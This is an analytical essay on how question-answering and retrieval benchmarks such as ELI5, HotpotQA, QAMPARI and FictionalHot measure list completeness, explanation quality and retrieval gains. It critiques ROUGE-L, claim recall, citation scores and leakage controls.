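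OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* page directly reports how often models give complete lists. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 gave a complete list with no extras for 574 of 745 questions, or 77.0%. It read only excerpts from search results, so an agent that could open the pages would probably do better. With one search provider, the share of lists it completed rose from 38.9% with one search turn to 64.7% with five and 76.5% with 25. In one failed run, a model never searched for one of the three rankings it needed and named only two of the five universities that met the question's conditions.

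A long list seems harder to complete than a short one with complicated conditions. Scales and colleagues broke ten QUEST questions into simpler ones, such as "1990s films", which had 20 clearly correct answers among the documents. With all the documents in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a recall of 70% on the original type of question and 50% on the simple ones, and its share of fully correct lists fell from 38% to 4%. That model is now old and the simple set has only 28 questions, but QAMPARI shows a similar pattern. One T5 system had an F1 of 40.0 on questions about the overlap of two Wikidata lists and 23.1 on simple Wikidata questions, which have nearly twice as many answers.

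### The whole class or only its famous members

The writer of a single-answer question chooses which fact to test. Suppose a producer made 13 films, five famous and eight obscure. A quiz writer will mostly ask about the famous ones, so a model that knows only those five could answer every question correctly. If asked to list all 13 films, the same model would name only five, a recall of 0.38.

Models are likely to have this kind of gap. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' ratings of how well known people, places and works are with the text the models had trained on. The ratings followed how often a name occurred in that text more closely than they followed its popularity on Wikipedia. The study didn't ask for lists, but a model has had little chance to learn about a film that its training text rarely mentions.

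Only a closed-book test can show such gaps, since a search agent can look up the films it doesn't know. ListQA has 9,045 closed-book questions with three to ten answers each, such as which Bruno Mars songs were nominated for a certain choreography award between 2010 and 2024. The best model that answered without first reasoning at length had an F1 below 37%. Reasoning improved the factual accuracy of every model tested with it, and supplying the Wikipedia page raised scores greatly, so the main difficulty was recalling the facts. Faulty gold answers explain little of the result, because an audit of 481 questions found errors in only eight. But many questions also require details about each item, and the scorer accepts only a properly formatted list, so the score understates how many names the models knew.

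A model may also know more members than it lists. When Gemini 1.5 Pro listed answers from 40 retrieved QUEST documents, the best single prompt reached 79% recall. When Scales and colleagues asked about each document's subject separately, recall rose to 91%, though precision fell from 92% to 74%. The same check would work on a model's memory. An evaluator would ask the model to list a producer's films, then ask about each missing film by name, mixing in films by other producers to catch a model that always agrees. Reporting recall separately for famous and obscure films would then show which part of the class the model doesn't know and which part it knows but fails to list.

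## Explanatory questions: what ELI5 measures

ELI5 is a collection of Reddit requests for explanations. A typical question asks why stale Oreos go soft while stale bread goes hard. No single name or date answers it, and two good explanations may have almost no phrases in common. ELI5 therefore resembles the way people use chatbots more than a trivia quiz does, but it is much harder to score. Most early studies used ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap and gives almost no indication of whether an explanation is true. Newer measures check individual claims, and their results depend on where those claims come from.

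### Popular answers as references

Fan and colleagues took threads posted up to July 2018 and kept those in which both the question and at least one answer had at least two more upvotes than downvotes. This left 272,000 questions. The highest-voted answer to each question serves as the reference, and its average length is 130.6 words. In 63% of the threads, at least one other answer also passed the vote threshold, but the original tests compared models' answers only with the highest-voted one.

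Fan and colleagues assembled a supporting text for each ELI5 question after the answers had been written, so the people who wrote the answers never saw it. They retrieved the 100 most relevant pages from a July 2018 crawl of the web, leaving out Reddit, and picked the sentences that shared the most distinctive words with the question. They then added the sentences on either side and joined everything into one text of about 860 words.

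Votes show that readers liked an answer, but those readers may not have checked it. Forum users know about this problem, and one answer in the dataset begins, "Good God, the amount of misinformation upvoted is hurting." The top answer about Oreos explains that a dry biscuit takes up moisture from the air while a moist loaf loses it. But bread also hardens in a sealed bag, because its starch recrystallises, so the answer is incomplete at best.

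Fan and colleagues audited 500 random pairs from the training data. They judged that 94.5% of the answers fully addressed the question, 65% of the document texts contained a complete answer, and 92% contained something relevant. The 94.5% figure does not measure accuracy. At least 29.5% of the sampled answers passed although their documents did not contain the whole answer, so the auditors cannot have confirmed them from the documents alone. Some of the failures are obvious. The top reply to a question about what a trip through Jupiter would be like was to read a novel by Arthur C. Clarke.

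*How Do We Answer Complex Questions* (Xu, Li and Choi, 2022) applied a stricter check and found more problems. Crowd workers examined 1,035 ELI5 question-answer pairs, and 19% failed. In 10% of the pairs the reply did not properly answer the question, and in 10% it rejected an assumption behind the question; some pairs had both problems. Replies that reject an assumption may still be good answers, since correcting a false assumption is often the most accurate response. Linguistics students also labelled the function of each sentence in the valid answers. About 42% of the ELI5 sentences gave examples, background, asides or remarks to other users instead of answering directly. A model that omits all of this will overlap less with the reference, even though it has left out no necessary facts.

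### Documents that made no difference

In the original results, adding the web documents to the question raised ROUGE-L from 22.7 to 22.8 for one model design and lowered it from 23.1 to 20.5 for another. Either the models made little use of the documents, or ROUGE-L did not reflect the benefit.

The ROUGE scores also did not match the results of a fact check. The best model, which wrote its own text, had a ROUGE-L of 23.1, while a system that copied sentences from the documents had 17.5. When Fan and colleagues compared a small sample of answers with the documents, 40% of the copied answers were accurate, but only 19% of the answers from the model that wrote its own text were fully accurate. They warn that ROUGE cannot rank a system that writes against one that copies. Crowd workers slightly preferred the less accurate model, choosing it in 57% of comparisons, and preferred the Reddit answer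 to any model's in at least 85.5%.

### First place with random documents

Two years later, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that led the public ELI5 leaderboard, then showed that its lead meant little. Their retriever selected seven Wikipedia paragraphs for each question, and a 486-million-parameter language model wrote an answer from them. The system scored 23.2 ROUGE-L on the test questions, compared with 17.4 for a competing system that combined BART with DPR.

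To test whether the system used what it retrieved, the researchers replaced the seven retrieved paragraphs with random ones from Wikipedia and changed nothing else. ROUGE-L on the validation questions fell from 24.4 to 24.2. Random paragraphs did just as well (23.9 against 23.7) even on the questions for which the retriever had found a page that people had marked as relevant.

Human volunteers also showed little preference between answers based on the retrieved paragraphs and answers based on random ones. When shown both versions, they preferred the retrieved version in 40% of comparisons and the random version in 33%, with 27% ties. With about 190 comparisons, a gap of that size could easily be chance, and under a different text-generation setting the volunteers preferred the random version more often, 37% to 31%.

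Another system had the same problem as the leader. BART scored 20.6 on the test questions without documents, 3.2 points more than with documents retrieved by DPR. Krishna and colleagues suggest that training on ELI5 leads models to ignore documents. The reference answers did not come from Wikipedia and share few distinctive phrases with the retrieved paragraphs, so a model gains little from them during training.

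#### Questions that also appear in the training data

Their other explanation is that the training set already contained most of the evaluation questions in some form. Fan and colleagues had tried to prevent this by choosing validation and test questions that shared few distinctive words with any other question, but that method misses paraphrases. Krishna and colleagues took 300 validation questions, retrieved the seven most similar training questions for each, and asked crowd workers to compare them. At least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set, far more than the roughly one third that Lewis and colleagues found in TriviaQA and NQ-open.

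In those short-answer sets, systems scored far higher on questions that had a paraphrase in the training data. On ELI5, a paraphrase made no visible difference to ROUGE-L. The leading system scored 24.3 on questions with a paraphrase and 24.8 on questions without one, though there were only 53 questions without one. The system may have learned nothing useful from the paraphrases, but it seems at least as likely that it did and that ROUGE-L failed to show it.

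#### Nonsense that beats real systems

Krishna and colleagues then scored answers that no one would accept. One baseline repeated the question five times, and another returned the answer to a random training question. The validation scores below use each answer's best match among all the human answers recorded for the question, about 12 on average.

| What the "answer" consists of | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
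| Output of RAG, the 2020 system that gave the method its name | 16.1 |
| Answer to a random training question | 16.2 |
| Output of BART with DPR | 18.5 |
| The question, repeated five times | 20.0 |
| Longest answer to the most similar training question | 20.7 |
| Longest human answer to the question itself | 21.2 |
| Output of Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |
| Best-matching answer to any of the seven most similar training questions | 28.5 |

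On ROUGE-L, repeating the question scored higher than two published systems, and the leading system scored higher than the human answers. The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, because Reddit users can read earlier replies and tend to avoid repeating them. But volunteers reversed the ROUGE-L ranking when they compared the leading system's answers with the longest human ones. They preferred the human answer in 68% of cases and the system's in 14%, or 72% and 17% with the other text-generation setting.

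### Why counting shared words fails

For a question such as "What causes traffic?", one person may explain how a single driver's braking spreads backwards, another may blame badly timed lights, and a third may compare cars to water in a pipe. All three answers can be good, yet most of the words they share will be "the", "of", "when" and "cars". Scoring against a single reference answer therefore rewards a model for choosing the same explanation as the Reddit user who wrote it, and even a dozen references cover only some of the alternatives.

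Common words alone account for a large part of the score. *RECOM* (2026) compared answers from several open models with human replies on Reddit, and also with replies picked at random. It counted single shared words and kept the best match. Answers from the model Mistral averaged 0.23 against the genuine replies and 0.16 against the random ones, which is about 70% as high.

Answer length also affects ROUGE-L. When Krishna and colleagues cut their system's answers to the first 37 tokens, the score was 20.8, and it rose steadily as they kept more text, reaching 24.4 at the full 187 tokens. Repeating the shortened text until it reached the original length added only 0.3 points. New sentences in the right style added more, whether or not they were true.

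Training a model to maximise ROUGE-L shows what the metric rewards. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen2.5 models this way and had GPT-4 rate the results from 1 to 5. The share of ELI5 answers rated at least 4 fell from 49% to 6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 66% to 51% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

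Training the larger model to imitate the reference answers gave even worse results, with only 2.5% of its answers scoring 4 or higher. The low scores may simply reflect how GPT-4 rates Reddit users' writing style, and Li and colleagues note that such judges give long replies higher scores. Even so, it is strange to judge a model against reference answers that a strong judge would reject.

### Long answers are hard for people to judge, too

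Krishna and colleagues conclude that only human evaluation is adequate, but their own volunteers struggled with it. Most were computer science students who had to assess explanations from history, politics and biology. They could look things up on Wikipedia, but said experts would judge the facts better. They took an average of two minutes on each pair of answers. The hardest answers to judge were those in which one part was right and another contradicted it, which was common in text from the models of the time.

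Xu and colleagues found the same difficulty in a different way. Their annotators agreed less often on a sentence's role when a model had written it than when a person had. A preference for one long answer over another is therefore weak evidence of its factual accuracy, particularly if the voters have no expertise and the better-written answer is wrong.

Model judges predict such preferences only moderately well. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large collection of human preferences between long answers, GPT-4o picked the same answer as people 68% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 69%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model, also reached 68%. Some of the remaining disagreement must come from people's differing tastes, which no judge could predict.

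### Claim recall

Stelmakh and colleagues responded to these problems by building ASQA, whose questions have short answers that a program can look for. Gao and colleagues kept the ELI5 questions and changed the scoring. Their ALCE benchmark uses 1,000 of them, with a corpus of 899 million web passages, and measures claim recall in three steps:

1. InstructGPT reads the reference answer and lists three short claims made in it.
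2. A second model, trained to recognise entailment, takes the system's answer and each claim in turn. It decides whether the claim follows from the answer.
3. The score is the share of the three claims that follow, averaged over all questions.

With N questions, an answer aₖ to question k, and claims cₖ₁ to cₖ₃ from its reference,

$$\text{Claim recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} E(a_k, c_{ki})$$

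where E is 1 if the answer entails the claim and 0 otherwise. Wording no longer matters much, and style doesn't matter at all. The difference from ROUGE-L is plain in Gao and colleagues' results:

| Answer | ROUGE-L | Claim recall |
|---|---|---|
| Top retrieved passage, unedited | 19.1 | 3.0 |
| LLaMA 13B with retrieved passages | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| ChatGPT with the top five passages | 20.6 | 12.0 |
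| ChatGPT with the five most useful of 100 passages | 21.2 | 21.3 |

Better passages raised ChatGPT's ROUGE-L by 0.6 points and its claim recall by 9.3. Someone relying on ROUGE-L would have concluded that the choice of documents didn't matter, as the 2019 results seemed to suggest.

Each step introduces errors. Gao and colleagues checked 120 claims by hand and found that 112 were relevant and faithful to the reference. The entailment model's verdicts on those claims agreed with the human verdicts 80% of the time. An error rate of 20% is large compared with scores of 12 or 14, so small differences between systems mean little.

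The absolute scores are low for other reasons. The top five passages contained only 9.6% of the claims, and the top 100 contained 31.8%. ChatGPT scored 18.6 without documents, more than with five passages. Gao and colleagues found that irrelevant passages distracted the model. The model may also have been trained on some of the Reddit threads. Longer answers have an advantage here, as they do on ASQA.

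#### A true answer that scores zero

Claim recall still uses one Reddit answer as the list of things worth saying. Suppose the reference answer on traffic jams explains how they can form with no obvious cause, and InstructGPT extracts three claims from it: a driver brakes briefly, each driver behind brakes a little harder, and cars further back come to a halt.

A model answers with four other claims: jams form when more cars enter a road than it can carry, crashes block lanes, roadworks narrow the road, and heavy rain makes drivers slow down. All four are true and useful, but none of the reference's claims follows from them. A second model repeats the three reference claims and falsely adds that most jams happen between midnight and 4 a.m.

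| Reply | Claim recall | Share of its claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, crashes, roadworks and rain | 0/3 = 0% | 4/4 = 100% |
| The three reference claims and a false one | 3/3 = 100% | 3/4 = 75% |

The reply without an error scores zero because, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the claims "may not cover all possible answers". The reply with an error gets full marks because the metric measures only recall, as it does for ASQA's short answers.

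A claim-recall score on ELI5 therefore measures only how many of the main points in one popular answer the model also made. Neither a low score nor a high one shows whether the model's answer contains false statements. A ROUGE-L score on ELI5 supports no conclusion about factual accuracy.

### Citation scores

ALCE also requires systems to cite passages after each sentence, which allows a check that doesn't use the Reddit answer. Citation recall is the share of sentences that follow from the passages they cite, taken together. A sentence without a citation scores zero. Citation precision penalizes needless citations. A citation fails if it does not support the sentence by itself and the other citations support the sentence just as well without it. All the citations of an unsupported sentence fail too.

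ChatGPT with five passages had a citation recall of 51.1 and a precision of 50.0 on ELI5. The passages it cited did not fully support about half of its sentences, though many of those sentences may be true. When ChatGPT answered from memory and a program added the best-matching passages as citations afterwards, both figures fell to 15.5, even though its claim recall was higher. Gao and colleagues found that such answers were often correct but resembled none of the retrieved passages.

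The automatic verdicts matched human judgments on 85.1% of sentences and 77.6% of individual citations, in a sample that also included ASQA. The entailment model can't detect partial support, so it sometimes rejects a citation that a reader would find helpful.

These scores measure whether an answer matches its sources, so a system that faithfully repeats an inaccurate web page gets full marks. A system can also score well without answering the question. On ASQA, returning the top passage with a citation to itself scored 99.4 on both measures. The same method scored only 3.0 for claim recall on ELI5, which is a good reason to report claim recall alongside the source-matching scores.

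### Checking every claim in the answer

To measure accuracy itself, an evaluator has to start from the model's answer instead of the reference answer. A program splits the model's answer into individual claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "it" with "the Faraday cage". The program then searches for evidence, and a model decides whether the evidence supports each claim. The score is the share of claims that are supported.

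That share depends on how the evaluator treats claims that are neither supported nor refuted. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts claims into supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual, and counts only supported claims as successes. An answer with seven supported claims, two unverifiable ones and one false one therefore scores 70%, even though it may contain only one error. Reporting each group separately distinguishes false claims from those that could not be verified.

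Splitting an answer into claims has become fairly reliable. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the original answer, and 13 made no sense out of context. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, found faults in 11 of 120 passages after splitting, including five in which the meaning had shifted slightly. These faults had only a small effect on its scores.

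Claims that remain too large cause more trouble. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the checking model tended to approve a statement with several parts when it had evidence for only some of them. For example, it might approve "Crashes and full moons cause traffic jams" when the evidence covers only crashes.

The checking model can also be generally too lenient. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) had experts assess long research reports. A model judge agreed with the experts on 69% of verdicts for citation recall and 75% for citation precision, and it was usually more lenient than they were. An evaluator who relies on such a judge will tend to overestimate how well the sources support an answer.

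Even when every claim is checked correctly, the share of supported claims doesn't measure whether an answer is complete. An answer can score 100% while making only one safe claim or leaving out the main cause. The share should therefore be reported with the number of claims and a measure of coverage, such as claim recall. ELI5 has no fixed list of necessary points, so coverage remains partly a matter of opinion.

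### Recent studies that still count shared words

Some newer papers don't rely on ROUGE-L alone to score ELI5 answers. *Equipping Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Document Structure Awareness* uses claim recall as its main measure. *FineRef* (2026) reports ROUGE-L alongside claim recall and citation scores, so readers can see whether the measures agree.

*Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) relies more on similarity. The researchers asked four open models 11,515 questions from another Reddit forum, AskReddit, and compared the answers with summaries of the human replies. ROUGE-L was between 7% and 13%. Cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of the two texts, was over 99% for every model. The researchers conclude that the models preserve the meaning of the human replies while using different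 words.

The 99% does not support that conclusion. All four models score within half a point of each other, which suggests that the measure gives a high score to almost any two texts of this kind. Comparing the answers with summaries of unrelated threads would have tested this. Krishnappa and colleagues also ran an entailment model. For the models with the clearest figures, it classed only 3% to 9% of the answers as supported by the summary, and most of the rest as neither supported nor contradicted. The results are also harder to interpret because one of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the summaries, and because many AskReddit questions ask for opinions and experiences, for which no answer is factually correct.

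Low overlap scores for strong models are equally hard to interpret. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the highest ROUGE score, 0.188, of the systems compared on a set of scientific questions, but Claude Opus 4.7 covered more of the expected points.

*Revisiting NLI* (2025) measured how often automatic verdicts on long answers match people's. ROUGE-L matched 28.6% of the time, while an entailment model and GPT-4o each matched 83.6% of the time. ROUGE-L did worse than random guessing would, so few long answers must have reached the threshold for being called correct. A lower threshold would have improved its score, but an evaluator can't know the right threshold until people have marked the answers.

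### The same fact in a short and a long answer

Short answers are easier to score than long ones, but using them to test a model's facts assumes that the results carry over to long answers. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested that assumption in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They prepared five factual questions for each of 600 Wikipedia topics, half of them popular and half obscure. Sixteen open models answered each topic's five questions one at a time, then all together in one long request. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the replies against the gold answers, and agreed with a human grader on 92% of the short replies and 95% of the long ones.

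For nearly every model, 73% to 78% of the facts had the same result in both formats, either right twice or wrong twice. Much of this agreement came from facts that the models got wrong both times. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also report the share right twice minus the share wrong twice, which ranged from −0.01 to −0.51. A model with 75% agreement would have got 37% of the facts right in both formats at −0.01, but only 12% at −0.51.

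In most of the remaining quarter of cases, the model answered the short question correctly but made a mistake or left the fact out in the long reply. Its short-answer score therefore overstated how much a reader would learn from the long answer.

Accuracy in the long replies also depended on the order of the questions. The models got 51% of the first facts right and 30% of the fifth. They got the next fact right 57% of the time after four correct facts in a row, but only 24% of the time after three errors. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as momentum, with errors leading to more errors.

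Both patterns could partly have simpler causes. If a model's accuracy varies by topic, it will get several facts in a row right on some topics and several wrong on others, even if no answer affects the next. The model that wrote the questions may also have put the best-known facts first. Comparing accuracy at each position in the long reply with accuracy on the same facts asked as separate questions would show how much of the decline the long format causes. The 16 models were also small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, so the gap may be different for leading models.

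## How the question set decides which retrieval method appears to win

Researchers also use TriviaQA, HotpotQA and similar benchmarks to compare retrieval methods. They give the same language model the documents each method retrieves, and treat the method with the highest score as the best. This works only if the score depends on the documents. On many popular benchmarks, a strong model can answer about half the questions without any documents. Even when the documents matter, the mix of questions can favour one retrieval method over another.

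### Two control runs

A claim about retrieval needs two extra runs with the same model and questions. In one, the model gets no documents. In the other, it gets the gold documents, which the dataset's builders recorded as evidence for the answer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, use these runs to judge how well a question set can test retrieval. Leakage is the model's accuracy without documents. Headroom, which they call "answerability accuracy", is what the gold documents add:

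$$\text{leakage} = \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}, \qquad \text{headroom} = \text{Acc}_{\text{gold}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}$$

Suppose a model gets 60% right without documents and 80% with the gold documents. A retriever that finds nothing useful will still score about 60%, and a perfect one about 80%. A method that scores 75% has gained 15 of the 20 available points, which is more informative than the 75% alone.

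Published comparisons often include a control run without retrieval but not one in which the model is given the gold documents. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) compares more than a dozen retrieval set-ups on three multi-hop sets, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and lists only the first control. Without the second, if every method scores 60, a reader can't tell whether the retrievers failed or the model couldn't use what they found.

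The two controls also don't show whether a model used a document it received. Replacing the documents with random ones tests this, and on ELI5 doing so made almost no difference. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) reports accuracy separately for questions where the system retrieved all the gold evidence and questions where it didn't. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses "knowledge-gap canaries", questions whose answers are not in the corpus, so any answer, even a correct one, must come from the model's memory.

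### Replacing the names

Liu and colleagues ran both controls on 74 HotpotQA questions. GPT-5 answered 50.0% correctly without documents and 83.8% with the gold ones, so the headroom was 33.8 points. They then tested four retrieval methods. HippoRAG and GraphRAG build a graph of the people, places and things in the documents and search it. OGRAG organises documents using an expert-defined scheme of concepts. SemanticRAG, the ordinary method, picks the documents whose numerical representations are closest to the question's.

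Liu and colleagues built SeedRG to remove the influence of memory. The program uses GPT-4o-mini to replace the names in a question, its answer and its documents with invented names of the same kind. For example, a question about the nationality of the Hurlingham Reggae Band's lead singer becomes one about "Mellow Vibes Harmony", and the answer changes from "Italian-Scottish" to "Galician-Welsh". SeedRG then runs the new question through a model three times without documents and discards it if any answer is correct.

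| GPT-5, 74 HotpotQA questions | Original names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 50.0 | 1.4 |
| Gold documents | 83.8 | 43.2 |
| HippoRAG | 86.5 | 47.3 |
| SemanticRAG | 83.8 | 44.6 |
| GraphRAG | 85.1 | 36.5 |
| OGRAG | 85.1 | 29.7 |

The gap between the best and worst methods grew from two questions with the original names to 13 with invented names, and SemanticRAG moved from last place to second.

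The sample is too small to rank methods with similar scores. HippoRAG leads SemanticRAG by two questions. It also beats the gold documents, which are supposed to represent perfect retrieval, by three. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the renamed questions, three of the four methods tied at 71.6.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the original benchmarks hide differences between retrieval methods, but in their 2Wiki results the methods differed more on the original questions. GPT-5's highest and lowest scores across the four methods were 18.6 points apart with the original names and 10.0 points apart with invented ones, and the gap also narrowed for the other two models tested. GPT-5 could answer 62.9% of the original 2Wiki questions from memory, so high leakage does not always make methods look alike. One possible reason is that poor documents cause a model to give wrong answers to questions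 it could answer correctly from memory.

Measured leakage also depends on whether a model guesses. Without documents, Claude correctly answered 13.5% of the renamed HotpotQA questions and GPT-5 answered 1.4%. Neither can know facts about invented people, but some of the questions have only two possible answers, so a guess can be right. Sample replies in the paper include "Unknown" and "Unclear", so GPT-5 may have guessed less. Telling models to guess in the no-document run would make their leakage easier to compare.

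#### Are the renamed questions equally hard?

Liu and colleagues argue that SeedRG preserves difficulty because the facts in each question and its documents keep the same pattern of connections. But GPT-5's accuracy with gold documents fell from 83.8% to 43.2%.

Part of this fall is expected, because memory no longer helps. GPT-5 could answer half of the original questions from memory. If it still got all of those right when given the gold documents, it must have answered 68% of the rest by reading (33.8 of the remaining 50 points). It should therefore score about 68% on equally hard questions with invented names, but its actual score is 24 points lower. That gap is well outside the margin of error, which is about 11 points for 74 questions.

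The replacement may have damaged some documents, for example by changing a name in one sentence but not in the next, so the answer no longer follows from the text. A scorer may also reject more correct answers when an invented name has no recorded aliases. If the texts are damaged, the gaps between methods may partly reflect how well each handles inconsistent names. Reading the 42 questions that GPT-5 missed when given the gold documents would show how often this happened.

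A wide spread of scores also doesn't prove that a test is good. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a third set of questions and documents from scratch. GPT-5's scores on the HotpotQA-style questions in this set ranged from 24.0 with GraphRAG to 67.0 with SemanticRAG, a much wider gap than on the renamed questions. But the new documents contradicted the tested model's prior knowledge in 53% to 70% of cases.

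#### Benchmark ageing

Leakage tends to grow over time because public questions and answers enter the training data of later models. Liu and colleagues call this benchmark ageing, but they don't measure it by testing successive models on the same set. A model can also answer HotpotQA questions without having seen HotpotQA, because it has learned more of Wikipedia. In both cases, the remedy is to have SeedRG produce new names whenever the old ones become known.

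A benchmark can also become less informative when retrievers are trained on its datasets. According to *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), researchers now routinely train on the datasets in BEIR, which was intended to test retrievers on unfamiliar material.

Replacing the names in a question is meant to stop models from recalling the answer, and checking whether it worked requires scoring their answers. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) changed the names in 2,391 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, then had models label each set of documents as sufficient, insufficient or contradictory. Without documents, models chose the right label 24% to 36% of the time, which the researchers took as evidence that the models couldn't recall the answers. But the three labels are equally common, so a model that always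 chose the same one would score 33% even if it remembered every answer.

### Fictional questions for search agents

In *ReSeek*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) built FictionalHot to test search agents, which are language models that decide for themselves when to search, what to search for and how to use the results (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*). Li and colleagues sampled a tenth of the questions in seven benchmarks and had GPT-5 rewrite them with invented names, such as "Lila Starling" for Taylor Swift. GPT-5 also wrote encyclopedia-style articles containing the new answers, and Li and colleagues added these articles to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

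The table gives exact-match scores for versions of Qwen2.5-7B. R1 is a version trained to reason without searching. Search-R1 (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and ReSeek (Li and colleagues) are search agents.

| Method | TriviaQA | FictionalHot |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 40.8 | 0.1 |
| R1, no search | 53.7 | 0.3 |
| RAG, one search | 58.5 | 1.2 |
| Search-R1 | 61.0 | 3.4 |
| ReSeek | 64.0 | 6.1 |

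Without looking anything up, R1 gets 88% of Search-R1's score on TriviaQA but 9% on FictionalHot. This is good evidence that most correct answers on TriviaQA come from memory, even for a small model.

FictionalHot is much weaker evidence about which agent searches best. ReSeek has the highest score but misses 94% of the questions, and Li and colleagues report no run in which the agents were given the gold documents. Scores could be this low because the questions are unanswerable as written, the retriever misses the new articles, or exact match rejects good answers.

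In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the corpus with Google Search, which has no information about the invented people, and ReSeek's score fell only from 6.1 to 5.9. They write that they expected this. But ReSeek's lead can't be due to finding the answers if it scores almost the same when they can't be found.

The agent may have guessed some answers correctly by luck, or it may have seen the questions in training. The main text lists NQ and HotpotQA as the training data, but an appendix lists "hot_benchmark", apparently the collection that includes FictionalHot. In another appendix, two versions of ReSeek score 38.8 and 29.1 on FictionalHot, while all the others score between 5 and 7. Li and colleagues don't explain these results, which look more like errors than successes.

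### Keyword search and dense retrieval

Much of the work on retrieval compares two ways of finding a passage. Keyword search looks for the question's words in each passage. Its standard formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words. A dense retriever is a neural network that turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. It can match "Who wrote" with "the author of", which keyword search would miss.

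Questions written from a passage, as SQuAD's were, favour keyword search because the writer tends to reuse the passage's words. Lee, Chang and Toutanova, who created NQ-open, found that keyword search did well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, where the question writers already knew the answers. They also found that a trained retriever did better than keyword search on real queries.

Obscure names are another difficulty for dense retrievers. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) introduced EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions generated from facts in Wikidata. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) gives the share of these questions for which the retrieved passages contained an answer:

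| Retriever | Top 20 passages | Top 100 passages |
|---|---|---|
| DPR (dense) | 56.6 | 70.1 |
| BM25 (keyword) | 70.8 | 79.2 |
| Both combined | 73.3 | 82.3 |

DPR represents common names well but has trouble telling rare ones apart unless its training included the same type of question. But BM25, as *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions* (2024) notes, isn't sensitive to how common an entity is. A rare name may even help BM25, since few passages contain it.

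The weakness comes at least partly from DPR's training. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* describes a dense retriever trained to imitate keyword search. It scored 69.4 for the top 20 passages, almost level with BM25, and combining it with DPR raised the score to 74.0.

Newer dense retrievers also seem to do better on questions about named people and places. Li and colleagues tried BM25 and three recent dense retrievers with their search agent and averaged the results over all eight question sets. BM25 did worst, and the three dense retrievers had similar scores. But the agent normally searched with one of the dense retrievers, so it may have learned to write queries that suit them.

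Obscure questions also make retrieval itself look more valuable. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a dataset of about 14,000 questions from Wikidata, and used Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-3 answered 19% correctly from memory, and GPT-J, a much smaller model, answered 16%. Because the models can answer so few of these questions from memory, even a mediocre retriever has plenty of room to help. The same retriever might add almost nothing on questions about famous people.

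### One search or several

HotpotQA's two question types need different kinds of search. The baseline model that Yang and colleagues built had similar token F1 scores on both when it received ten paragraphs that included the right two. When it had to search Wikipedia, its scores moved far apart:

| Question type | Ten supplied paragraphs | Full wiki | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 59.1 | 30.4 | 28.7 |
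| Comparison | 55.1 | 50.7 | 4.4 |

Yang and colleagues explain that comparison questions usually name both things to look up. For example, "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?" contains the titles of both articles. A bridge question leaves one of them out. To find which team the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic plays for, a system needs the article on Buddy Hield, whose name isn't in the question. A single search will probably find the tournament and miss the player. A system that searches in steps can read about the tournament, find Hield's name there and then search for it.

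Guessing may also keep the scores on comparison questions up, since many have only two possible answers.

The mix of questions therefore affects how useful step-by-step search appears. Yang and colleagues' averages imply that about 80% of the development questions are bridge questions. Suppose a new method recovers half of the 28.7 points lost on bridge questions and leaves comparison scores unchanged. It would gain 11.5 points on HotpotQA, 7.2 on a set with equal numbers of each type, and none on a set with only comparison questions.

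### Several answers, corpus date and passage length

When a question has several correct answers, it helps to retrieve passages that cover different ones. Suppose the question is who ruled France in 1830. If a test accepts only "Louis-Philippe I", five passages about him are fine. On ASQA, the fifth would be more useful if it were about Charles X, who also ruled that year. A retriever that avoids near-duplicates may therefore score higher on ASQA but lower on NQ-open, where a varied selection can push out a passage that states the answer more clearly.

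On QAMPARI, which retriever appears better also depends on the measure. With the same T5 design, keyword search had higher recall and DPR had higher precision.

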